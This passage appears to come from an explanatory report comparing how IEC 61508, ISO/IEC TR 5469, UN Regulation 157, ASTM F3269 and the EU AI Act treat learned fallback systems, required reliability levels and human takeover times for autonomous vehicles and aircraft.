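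IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, has four levels of reliability. If a safety function is needed no more than once a year, it must fail less than once in every 100 times it is needed at level 2, once in 1,000 at level 3 and once in 10,000 at level 4. The Auto GCAS tests, which put the failure rate below about one in 560, would meet the numerical limit for level 2 but not for level 3. A robotaxi that needs its fallback once in 1,000 hours would use it several times a year, so an hourly limit would apply instead, which at level 4 is one dangerous failure in 100 million hours.

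The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults at levels 2 to 4. This is the closest any of these standards comes to excluding a learned fallback, but a developer may still depart from the recommendation with a good enough justification.

The standard covers the computer as well as the program, including random hardware faults and the tools that produce the software. At level 4, an independent organisation must assess the work. A manufacturer can use a processor's existing safety certificate as part of its evidence, but the standard doesn't require a certified processor.

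ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) explains how functional safety applies to AI. It is a technical report, so its guidance is not binding. It divides AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for the first, extra methods can fill the gaps for the second, and no known methods are adequate for the third. Its suggestions include a supervisor that keeps an AI system within fixed limits and a mechanism for switching to another system. In Black-Box Simplex, for example, engineers could apply existing safety standards to the monitor while a neural network proposed the emergency plans.

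### How the requirements compare

| Law or standard | Is a fallback required? | May it be learned? | How long does a person get? | Must the computer be certified? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Optional, but people must be able to halt the system safely | Yes | Not specified | No |
| UN Regulation 157 | Yes | Yes, if the approval authority accepts it | At least 10 seconds, except after a severe failure | No, the authority approves the vehicle |
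| UN driverless rules | Yes | Yes, if the safety case supports it | The system must check that the person is ready | The safety case covers it |
| ASTM F3269 | Yes | In principle, if engineers can assure it | Not specified | No, but it needs evidence of reliability |
| IEC 61508 | If the hazard analysis calls for one | Discouraged at levels 2 to 4 | Not specified | No, but assessors examine it |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Suggested | Possibly, depending on its class | Not specified | No |

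Only Regulation 157 specifies how many seconds a person has to take over, and it applies to a driver sitting in the car. US federal rules set no such limit for remote assistance, so a robotaxi that stops at a junction to request help can legally be programmed to wait there until someone responds, unless state or local traffic law requires it to move.
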